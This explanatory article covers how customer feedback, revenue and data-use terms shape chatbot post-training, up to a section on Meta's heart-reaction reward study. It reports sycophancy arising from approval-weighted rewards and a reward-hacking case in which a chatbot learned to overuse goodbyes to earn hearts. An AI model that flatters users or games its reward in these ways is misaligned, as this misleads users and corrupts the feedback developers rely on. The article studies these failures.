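# How commercial use and customer feedback shape the values of AI models after release

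## How a model goes on changing after release

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are commercial products, and their developers keep revising them while they are on sale. A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to other text. Developers set the weights by training. The model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. It then goes through post-training, the stages that give it its manner, skills and refusals. Developers guide post-training partly with deployment feedback, which is any information from real use of a released model that they use to change that model or its successors. Much of this information comes from customers, so selling a model may also shape its values, meaning its tendencies on questions of honesty, harm and whose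 interests count.

Chatting with a released model does not change its weights, whatever the user thinks of the answers. To change the model, the company has to train an update or a successor and swap it in, often under the same product name. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and gave it five major updates in its first year, most of them to do with personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The same model name can therefore refer to different weights at different times. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes that model's training and test results, cautions that scores for older models still in service come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores at launch.

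### The order of post-training

OpenAI starts from a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, and begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model practises imitating a broad set of ideal responses, which humans or existing models have written. User information can enter here in two ways. Real requests can serve as the prompts to which somebody writes an ideal answer, and an answer that a user accepted or corrected can itself serve as the example. (Whether a company may use a given customer's conversations like this depends on the terms of the account.)

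Next the developer decides what to reward. A reward signal is a score for a response that makes similar responses more or less likely in future. OpenAI says its own signals are based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave) and liked by users. Only the last is customer feedback in the ordinary sense. Users may give this feedback explicitly, such as with a thumbs-up, or developers may infer it from behaviour, such as keeping an edit or repeating a request. Since people cannot rate every response a model writes in training, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a response, and use its predictions as the scores.

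The developer then uses these signals in reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and the developer adjusts the weights so that higher-scoring kinds of response become more likely. How much each signal counts towards the score matters as much as which signals are chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer to a weak essay scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If it makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.60, and the model can learn to flatter even if nobody at the company wanted it to. In this example, the flattering answer scores higher once approval makes up more than about 29% of the total.

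Companies can also train on usage data at this stage without training the model towards users' opinions. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI took conversations representative of real traffic, scored the model's responses for sycophancy (roughly, telling users what they want to hear), and used the scores as a reward signal to reduce it. OpenAI decided what counted as a good answer in the situations drawn from real use. We can therefore infer very little about the direction of users' influence just from knowing that a company trains on their conversations.

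The company evaluates a candidate model before releasing it. OpenAI runs safety tests and offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, and its in-house experts spend time talking to the candidate. Real use also influences these evaluations. One of the GPT-5 test sets, the Production Benchmarks, consists of long conversations that resemble production data. Tests affect which weights the company is willing to ship, although they don't change the weights themselves, so a missing test can matter a good deal. When OpenAI shipped a GPT-4o update in April 2025, it had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days.

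The last step before general release is an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of the model and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of usage. The test doesn't train the model, but the company learns from the results, and if it ships the version that users preferred, their preferences have selected the weights that everybody gets.

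OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training independently and then combines them into a single updated model. If the updated model behaves in a new way, outsiders can't easily tell which adjustments caused it, and the company's own staff may not find it much easier.

### Weights, prompts, memory and routing

When people say their chatbot has changed, they may be describing any of four kinds of change, only one of which involves new weights in the model that answers.

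A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Editing it changes the model's behaviour quickly and for everyone, but a prompt that asks for bluntness can only make the model as blunt as its weights already allow. OpenAI describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than post-training. When it withdrew the GPT-4o update, OpenAI first edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version of the model.

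Memory is information about a user that the product stores and feeds into later conversations, so two people can get quite different answers from identical weights. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

Routing means that the product passes a request to one model instead of another. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them, with smaller versions taking over once a user reached a usage limit. A user could notice a clear difference in character from one day to the next although no model had changed. OpenAI continuously trains the router on real usage, including when users switch models and which responses they prefer. This customer feedback changes the router's weights, but the models that write the answers keep the tendencies they had.

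New weights change a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies in how it behaves across many situations. To show that customers altered a disposition, a comparison must vary the weights while keeping the system prompt, memory and routing the same. A user's impression that the product got friendlier last week does not separate the effect of new weights from the effects of these other factors. Fine-tuning for a single customer, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, also changes the weights, but normally only in the copy that the customer uses.

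### Sycophancy and compliance

Commercial pressure could plausibly push a model towards either of two dispositions that are easy to run together.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction. For example, a model might call a business plan ready for investors even though the plan leaves out rent. Compliance is willingness to do what a user or customer asks, including things the model might otherwise refuse or object to, such as writing a threatening letter to a neighbour.

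A model can be compliant or sycophantic without being both. A compliant model that isn't sycophantic might write the letter but say bluntly that sending it would be foolish and possibly criminal. A sycophantic model might refuse to write any of it, yet assure the user that they are completely right about the neighbour without having heard the neighbour's side.

Sycophancy and compliance also change separately in practice. On a fixed set of prompts, OpenAI measured a sycophancy score of 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. On requests for content that OpenAI forbids, the new model did significantly better than GPT-4o at withholding illicit advice but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and on sexually exploitative material, although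 staff who read the outputs in the last category judged them to be of low severity. The evidence is limited because language models graded the forbidden-content tests, and such tests measure compliance only with requests that the developer's own policy rules out.

OpenAI trains its models to rank its own system messages above instructions from developers who build on the models, and developers' instructions above users'. If a shop's chatbot refuses to discuss a competitor's prices because the shop told it not to, it is putting the shop's instructions above the customer's request.

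### Who pays, and why a developer listens

Individual subscribers to a chatbot or coding tool can cancel whenever they like. The financial data firm PitchBook (2026) describes retention at consumer-weighted AI companies as "behavioral rather than contractual", meaning that people stay because they keep wanting to use the product. The developer therefore has a direct reason to care whether an ordinary conversation feels good. People on free plans pay no subscription fee, but their ratings and their behaviour in A/B tests also matter to the developer.

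Businesses whose software sends requests to a model through its programming interface typically pay by volume, and they can also leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing that much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments, under contracts that let customers cut their usage or terminate at short notice. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it must pay for much of this even if customer demand falls short. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports more than 1,900 customers worth at least $1 million each over twelve months, including about 250 worth at least $10 million each. Replacing one of those 250 would take more than 40,000 subscribers paying $20 a month.

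Some of these businesses are operators, which build a product on another company's model and set instructions for it. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, gives the example of a retailer's customer service bot. The operator pays for the model but someone else talks to it, and their interests can differ. Operators need a model that follows their instructions and keeps behaving as it did when they built the product. Rijo lists reasons from the prospectus why business customers might hold back, including confident wrong answers, shifting usage limits and the retirement of older models, none of which is a demand for flattery. Anthropic tells investors that businesses choose Claude partly because it follows written rules about safety and honesty. Anthropic has an incentive to say this because it is selling shares, but commercial pressure need not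 always make a model's values worse.

Governments buy AI models too, and unlike other customers, they can investigate or regulate the seller as well as take their business elsewhere. Anthropic lists its conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). Franzen notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, sent the company an investigative demand in October 2026.

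OpenAI's revenue now comes about equally from consumers and businesses. At the start of 2026, consumers supplied roughly 60% and businesses 40%. By August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling shareholders that most revenue came from business customers, which the company had not expected before the end of the year (凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of CNBC's reporting). 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) attributes about half of the third quarter's $10 billion in revenue to each group and reports more than 100 million paying users. These statements do not quite agree, so the split can't be given more precisely than "about half". OpenAI also made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in that quarter, so it needs the revenue from both groups.

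Anthropic relies much more on business customers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, of which about $13.1 billion, or 80%, came from fees based on usage. Kahn attributes those fees to enterprise customers, though an individual programmer can also pay by usage and a company can buy subscriptions. The figure is probably close to the enterprise share, which PitchBook independently estimated at 80% in June, before the prospectus appeared. The rest of the revenue comes from subscriptions; Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising business in the filing. The two companies' total revenues are harder to compare. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but it counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue,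 whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks customers' dislike of three successive Claude Opus models was one reason Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter. He also cites a strong rival model from OpenAI, problems over data retention and perhaps the season. The revenue figures don't show how much each of these contributed. Even knowing that customers disliked a model wouldn't tell us which of its dispositions they disliked.

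Revenue can explain why a developer would want to please a client, but not how that client's wishes get into the model's weights. The clients who spend the most don't necessarily supply the most feedback. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and those ratings come from people chatting in ChatGPT. A bank that spends millions on the programming interface may never rate a response, and may instead tell a sales team what it wants. Anyone who claims that commerce has shaped a model's values therefore has to show which clients changed which disposition, and by what route.

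## Whose conversations may be used for training

Whether a company may train on a conversation depends mainly on the type of account. OpenAI and Anthropic train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user declines, and on conversations from business accounts only if the business agrees. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

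### Personal and business accounts

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. On personal plans, OpenAI may train on users' prompts and the model's replies. Its consumer FAQ also lists images and files. Anthropic treats its Free, Pro and Max plans as consumer accounts. Its programming interface (API) and its products for workplaces, governments and schools fall under commercial terms.

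The type of account determines whether a user counts as a consumer or a commercial customer, whatever work they do on it, so "consumer data" can include a lot of professional work. A freelance programmer who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from a personal Pro plan counts as a consumer even if all the code is for a paying client, while a programmer who does the same job through a bank's API account counts as a commercial customer.

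| Account | Does the company train on it by default? | How to change that | How long the company keeps conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT and Codex, personal plans | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls, or use the privacy portal | OpenAI's training page gives no period |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | No | The organisation can choose to share, where OpenAI offers it | OpenAI's training page gives no period |
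| OpenAI API | No | An owner can turn on sharing for some or all projects | Not at all for customers with zero data retention |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user declines | Turn off model improvement in the privacy settings | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Claude for Work | No | A member can release a conversation by rating it | 30 days for the strongest models, up to 5 years for rated conversations |
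| Claude API | No | An administrator can join a programme for sharing coding sessions | 30 days for the strongest models, up to 2 years for shared sessions |

### How the defaults changed

Before March 1, 2023, OpenAI could use data that business customers sent through its API to improve its models unless they had opted out, according to an unofficial copy of its old policy kept by dao-ai. Since then, it has needed customers to opt in.

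An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on consumers' chats unless Anthropic had flagged them for safety review, the user had reported them, or the user had opted in. In August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that a pop-up would ask existing users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. After October 8, they had to answer before they could keep using Claude. For users who agreed, Anthropic extended the retention period from 30 days to five years. The change applied only to new chats and old ones that users resumed.

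Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. The law firm Goldfarb told its clients that Anthropic would now train on their data unless they opted out (Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025)). This default probably matters a lot for how much data Anthropic gets, because many people click through a pop-up without reading it and so accept the answer already selected. Anthropic's help pages still refer to users allowing it to use their chats, while its privacy policy, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, refers to users opting out.

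GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, made a similar change in 2026 for its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) gave individual users a month's notice that from April 24 the company would train AI models on their prompts, Copilot's outputs, code snippets and the surrounding context unless they opted out. The change covered the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but not Business or Enterprise. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* adds filenames, repository structure and feedback to the list. GitHub may share all this data with Microsoft, but not with outside model suppliers. People who had already opted out kept that setting, and students and teachers who get the Pro plan free are exempt, according to Heise's *Only with opt-out*.

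GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, justified the change by saying that real use improves the models. The company had already tested this on data from Microsoft employees, and programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions as a result. This is evidence that usage data pushes a coding model toward suggestions that programmers accept, though it doesn't show whether the accepted code was any better.

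Comparisons of companies' terms go out of date quickly. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of leading developers' privacy policies, cites versions of Meta's and Microsoft's policies consulted in May 2025. That was almost a year before GitHub's change, so anyone using the study today needs to check its entries against the current terms.

### Ratings and safety flags

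OpenAI says it may train on an entire conversation if the user rates a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's consumer rules are much the same. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years, along with any custom style or preferences the user had set, and may train on it. It first removes the link to the user's identity, and it does not combine the rated conversation with the user's other chats. It also excludes files in connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied their contents into the chat.

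Rating a response can also make a business conversation available for training. According to the commercial edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, an employee can share a conversation by clicking thumbs up or down, even if the company never agreed to share anything. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by switching the buttons off. OpenAI is more cautious with API customers. Its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes a feedback button for the Playground, a web page where developers try out OpenAI's models. The button stays off until an owner enables it, and it offers only a thumbs-down.

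Because of these exceptions, companies probably get a skewed sample from people and businesses that otherwise withhold their data. They see the conversations that users chose to rate. If users rate annoying refusals more often than adequate answers, refusals will be overrepresented in the sample compared with ordinary use. We can't tell from the terms alone how large that effect is.

Anthropic may also use conversations that it flags for safety review, even if the user has declined training. According to its help pages, it uses them to detect violations of its usage policy and enforce it, including by training models for its Safeguards team. The privacy policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, also allows Anthropic to use flagged chats to "advance AI safety research", which the earlier policy did not mention. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety systems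 gave them for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*.

A flagged chat may have no effect on Claude's own values. A filter that detects requests for help with fraud is normally a separate model, so training it doesn't change how Claude talks to anyone, although it may change which conversations Anthropic blocks. Safety research is broader and could include experiments on Claude itself. In either case, Anthropic is unlikely to train the model to please the user whose chat was flagged.

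### What turning the setting off does

At OpenAI, opting out of training applies only to new conversations, so someone who opts out after a year of using ChatGPT doesn't withdraw that year's conversations. Users can turn training off and still keep their chat history, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Codex has a separate setting for training on full coding environments, which the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect. For a sensitive question, a user can open a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI doesn't train on, but saving it turns it into an ordinary chat that follows the account's usual settings.

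Anthropic's opt-out goes further back, excluding a user's old chats as well as new ones from future training. Anthropic also excludes any chat that the user deletes. But data already used stays in training runs under way and in models already trained. Anthropic's incognito chats, like OpenAI's temporary ones, stay out of training even when the user allows training on other chats.

Neither company offers to remove a person's influence from a finished model, which would be hard to do. Training adjusts the same weights in response to an enormous number of examples, rather than storing each conversation as a record that somebody could find and delete. The straightforward way to remove one person's contribution is therefore to retrain the model without it. Anthropic tells users in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that they can ask it to delete personal data, but that these rights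 are limited and that requests involving its training data are complicated to act on.

### Free tokens and coding partners

Some businesses do let OpenAI or Anthropic train on their data. OpenAI gives free daily usage to some API customers who share their prompts and the responses they get. It measures this usage in tokens, which are short pieces of text; a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Customers in usage tiers 3 to 5 can get up to a million free tokens a day on larger models such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and up to ten million on smaller ones. The limits for tiers 1 and 2 are a quarter as high.

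OpenAI decides which customers qualify for free tokens in exchange for sharing their traffic, and customers can see on their settings page whether they qualify. The free tokens apply only to shared traffic, up to a limit, and OpenAI charges normal rates above it. Customers can stop sharing at any time, and OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before ending the scheme.

API customers can also share their evaluations, the tests they use to check how well a model does their particular job. OpenAI currently runs up to seven shared evaluations a week for free. Customers who share data from reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores for its answers to their own tasks, pay less to use the resulting model. OpenAI's permission to use that data is separate from who can use the fine-tuned model. A shared evaluation could be unusually informative because it shows what the business counts as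 a good answer. OpenAI says it may use shared data to inform its own future evaluations as well as for training.

A million free tokens a day could cover most of a start-up's needs, but would barely reduce the bill of a company spending millions a year. OpenAI also bars Enterprise customers from sharing prompts and responses, and customers with zero data retention can't join any of these schemes. The business conversations OpenAI receives this way therefore probably come disproportionately from small developers.

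The people who agree to share conversations may not be the people who wrote them. Only an organisation's owner can turn sharing on, and the owner must confirm that they have the necessary permissions. If a small shop runs its customer service bot on OpenAI's API and turns on sharing for that project, it gets the free tokens in return for sharing what its customers typed. OpenAI's description of the scheme doesn't mention a way for those customers to control sharing themselves.

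Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a program through which organisations can share coding sessions with Anthropic. It covers only Claude Code sessions that run through Anthropic's own API. An administrator signs up on behalf of everyone in the organisation, and members are told that it has joined. Customers who prepay can join from their settings, those who pay by invoice have to ask their account manager whether they are eligible, and those with zero data retention can't take part. An organisation can leave at any time, but Anthropic keeps the sessions it has already received for up to two years.

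The current terms mention no payment. In 2025, Anthropic gave partners a discount through July 31, including $0.09 off every million tokens of cached text (text the model reuses from earlier requests). Organisations that join today help improve a product they depend on, and perhaps hope it will get better at work like theirs.

### Keeping data without training on it

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention as well as a promise not to train on their data. Under zero data retention, the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies. If a company stores conversations, a hacker can steal them and a court can demand them. DeepLearning.AI's article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes how a court in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that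 users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data.

Anthropic suspended this arrangement for its strongest models in June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, even customers with zero retention had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days if they wanted to use these models. Anthropic did this for security, to catch attackers who reword a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through. A system that discards each request immediately can't detect this pattern. Anthropic said its employees could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing.

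Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5, one of the models affected, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. In September Anthropic responded with a compromise designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans it for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. Until the system was ready, eligible customers got zero data retention back on Fable 5 and 5.1. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November business customers could keep the data on their own servers.

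In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had never trained on business data without explicit permission and never would. It also said the new safeguards don't change how the model behaves. Within about three months, customers' objections led Anthropic to change where it keeps their data, but this isn't an example of customers changing Claude's values. OpenAI has promised approved businesses zero data retention on its most capable models, and is building its own system for detecting misuse without reading prompts. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two plans in September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

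### Whose preferences the data can carry

Under these rules, the conversations that OpenAI and Anthropic can train on come mostly from consumers, with some from developers who have agreed to share. At Anthropic, this excludes most of the usage that brings in revenue, unless business customers choose to share their data. Any influence those customers have on Claude's values therefore probably comes more from what they ask the company for than from their conversations. Outsiders can't tell from the terms whose data a company actually uses, because that also depends on how many people opt out and how the company samples from everyone else.

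Contributing a conversation also doesn't give a user a say in what the model learns from it. Cox (2026), who saw internal documents, reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies. Some of those documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, so a contractor may mark down a reply for flattery that the user enjoyed.

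Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the contractors don't see usernames but sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the person. OpenAI tries to remove personal details first but acknowledges that some get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review, and Constantin reports that it does so for users who have training switched on. Google's Gemini chatbot carries a notice that humans review some saved chats.

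People who opt out still get a model shaped by other people's conversations, and opting out may move that model further from what they want. In a hypothetical group of 100 users whose preferences count equally in training, 60 prefer flattering answers and 40 prefer frank ones. If 20 of the frank group opt out, the share of the remaining users who prefer flattery rises from 60% to 75%. People who care about privacy may have the same taste in answers as everyone else, and then opting out wouldn't shift the balance. But if their tastes differ, they can only make their preferences count in training by sharing conversations they wanted to keep private.

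## Turning chat ratings and reactions into a reward

Before reactions such as thumbs and hearts can change a model's weights, the developer has to turn them into a reward. Meta described this process in unusual detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The company trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot to attract more hearts, then tested them on the chatbot's users.

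### From a click to new weights

Suppose a user asks for a birthday message for a sister, likes the result and presses a heart. The log holds the conversation, the response and the reaction. The developer labels this response 1 and labels responses that got no reaction 0. The 0 is partly a guess, because a user who didn't react may still have liked the response.

The developer then trains a reward model to predict the label. For single reactions, the standard method is binary classification. The reward model reads the conversation and the response and gives a probability p that the user will react. If the true label is s, the reward model's error, or loss, is

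loss = −[s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its average loss. If the reward model predicted a 10% chance that a response would get a heart, the loss is 2.30 if the user gives one and only 0.11 if not, so an unexpected heart changes the model much more than the expected lack of one.

For choices between two responses shown side by side, which ChatGPT also collects, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

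P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only the difference between scores matters. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the user's actual choice.

A heart reaction comes with no second response to compare against, and the user may have been pleased by something earlier in the conversation. Han and colleagues tested how much the missing comparison matters. They took a public Anthropic dataset of paired responses, discarded one response from each pair, and trained a binary classifier on the rest. The classifier was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two responses than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. However, the labels came from people Anthropic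 had asked to compare responses, so the test shows that single labels can work but not how much worse spontaneous reactions are.

The reward model then scores the chatbot's responses during reinforcement learning. No user sees these responses. The developer usually combines these scores with those from other reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how much the weights change. Finally, the developer runs a live A/B test to see whether users react more often to the new version.

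### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta could have used thumbs up, thumbs down, or whether people kept talking. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot.

Hearts predicted retention best. Users who hearted a ten-percentage-point higher share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These figures control for how many prompts the user sent that day and how often they generated images.

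Users decide which responses get hearts, but Meta chose hearts as the reaction to reward. It made that choice before training anything, using a commercial criterion, which was whether people who gave a reaction kept using the product. If people had given some other reaction to useful but unwelcome answers and then gradually stopped using the product, that reaction would have failed the test.

The correlation also doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, since people who already like a chatbot probably react more and come back more. And ten percentage points is a very large difference when only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. Even if the whole correlation were causal, the largest gain in hearts that Meta achieved would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report the live test's effect on hearts but not on retention.

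### Three versions of Meta AI

Only 0.1% of messages received hearts, so a reward model could be right 99.9% of the time by predicting that nobody reacts. Han and colleagues therefore built a set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. At the natural rate, collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. They trained a small version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model, to predict the hearts. When given two randomly chosen later responses, one with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time.

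They also compared the reward model's scores with the results of past live tests. For ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, they averaged the scores on responses to the same 10,000 prompts. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in those tests. Meta could therefore use the score to predict whether users would react well to a new version, and block it if they would not. Ten versions is a small sample, though, and the correlation may not hold for a chatbot trained to raise the score.

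The main experiment compared three versions of a larger Llama 3 model, each trained on a weighted combination of helpfulness, safety and heart rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, and both rewards were based on comparisons by professional annotators. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which is 0%, 9% or 23% of the total weight. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, with real user prompts for hearts and deliberately provocative ones for safety. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training moved it towards the best-scoring one.

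| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

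The live test covered at least a million prompts per version. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million responses to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from under 1% to almost 19%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. This matters much less for the aggressive version because its gain is so much larger.

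Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, but the differences between scores can be converted into preference rates. As a rough estimate from the average scores, annotators would prefer the baseline's response to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. This suggests a real loss in the aggressive version and a slight one in the moderate version.

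The evidence on compliance is weaker. Both heart-trained versions gave more unsafe responses than the baseline, but tripling the weight on hearts didn't increase the number further. Han and colleagues give no margin of error for these rates, so the rise of about 1.4 percentage points might partly be chance. Users would have noticed the change in tone most, since the heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their responses were about the same length. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, so training on hearts did little to reward accuracy.

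### Goodbyes and refusals

The aggressive version learned to overuse sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", even when the user wasn't leaving. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The cause was in the training data. Meta had chosen hearts because they predicted that people would return, but people often press a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model therefore gave goodbyes a high score, even though users were happy because of the conversation that came before. The chatbot learned to earn a higher score by trying to end conversations, without serving anybody better, which is an example of reward hacking.

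Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving hearts a low weight. They also suggest counting the heart reward only when a response scores well for helpfulness. A chatbot could then still say goodbye to someone who was leaving, but would gain nothing by saying it to everyone.

People seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing was right, and the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried removing unsafe examples from the training data with a simple safety classifier, but this barely helped, perhaps because the proper refusals that remained still had no hearts. They left most of the data as it was and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the problem. Whether the finished chatbot refuses a dangerous request depends partly on how much weight the company gives the safety reward relative to hearts.

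### Who reacts and who doesn't

Heart reactions on Meta AI are concentrated in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. The versions trained on hearts gained most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Someone who gets a correct answer to a practical question, such as how to descale a kettle, probably uses it without leaving a heart.

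*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models a signal such as copying a response as Y = Y\* × T. Y\* is 1 if the user liked the response, T is 1 if the user was inclined to act on it, and the company sees only the product, Y. A Y of 0 can therefore mean a satisfied user who doesn't copy things, a dissatisfied user who would have copied a better answer, or a dissatisfied user who never copies anything.

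Reaction counts can easily depend more on how inclined users are to react than on how good the replies are. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 companionship replies, half of them good, and 100,000 answers about tax, 90% of them good. If users put hearts on 1% of the good companionship replies and 0.1% of the good tax answers, companionship gets 500 hearts and tax gets 90. A reward model trained on this data would score companionship replies much higher.

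Reinforcement learning removes some of this bias because it compares responses to the same prompt, so a tax answer is compared only with other tax answers. But a tax answer written in the style of a supportive friend may still score higher than a plain one, because the reward model was trained on other conversations where that style received heart reactions. Users who leave reactions can therefore change how the chatbot talks to users who don't.

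Wang and colleagues correct for the bias by estimating each response's quality together with its chance of getting a reaction. On a dataset about safety, their reward model explained 79% of the variation in people's real ratings, against 55% for one that treated every missing reaction as dislike. On a general dataset, HelpSteer, the figures were 31% and 12%. However, they simulated the reactions, and their simulated users reacted to at least 10% of the responses they liked, which is far more often than users give hearts.

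*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) addresses the simpler problem of estimating a chatbot's average quality from sparse thumbs ratings. In tests that also used simulated bias, the method's estimates come within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true figure. The method requires only rough estimates of how often users give a thumbs up and how much more often they give a thumbs down. It could help a company monitor its product, but it doesn't identify which individual responses to reward.

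The number of people behind the reactions also matters. A heart-reaction rate of 0.1% could come from many people reacting once or a few people reacting often. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared datasets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other, and the one with more users consistently produced the better reward model.

Asking everyone for a rating would reduce this bias, but people rate generously when asked. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users rated a model and answered an AI interviewer's questions about it. Their ratings were more lenient than their answers, and the two were only weakly correlated.

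### Learning from what users write next

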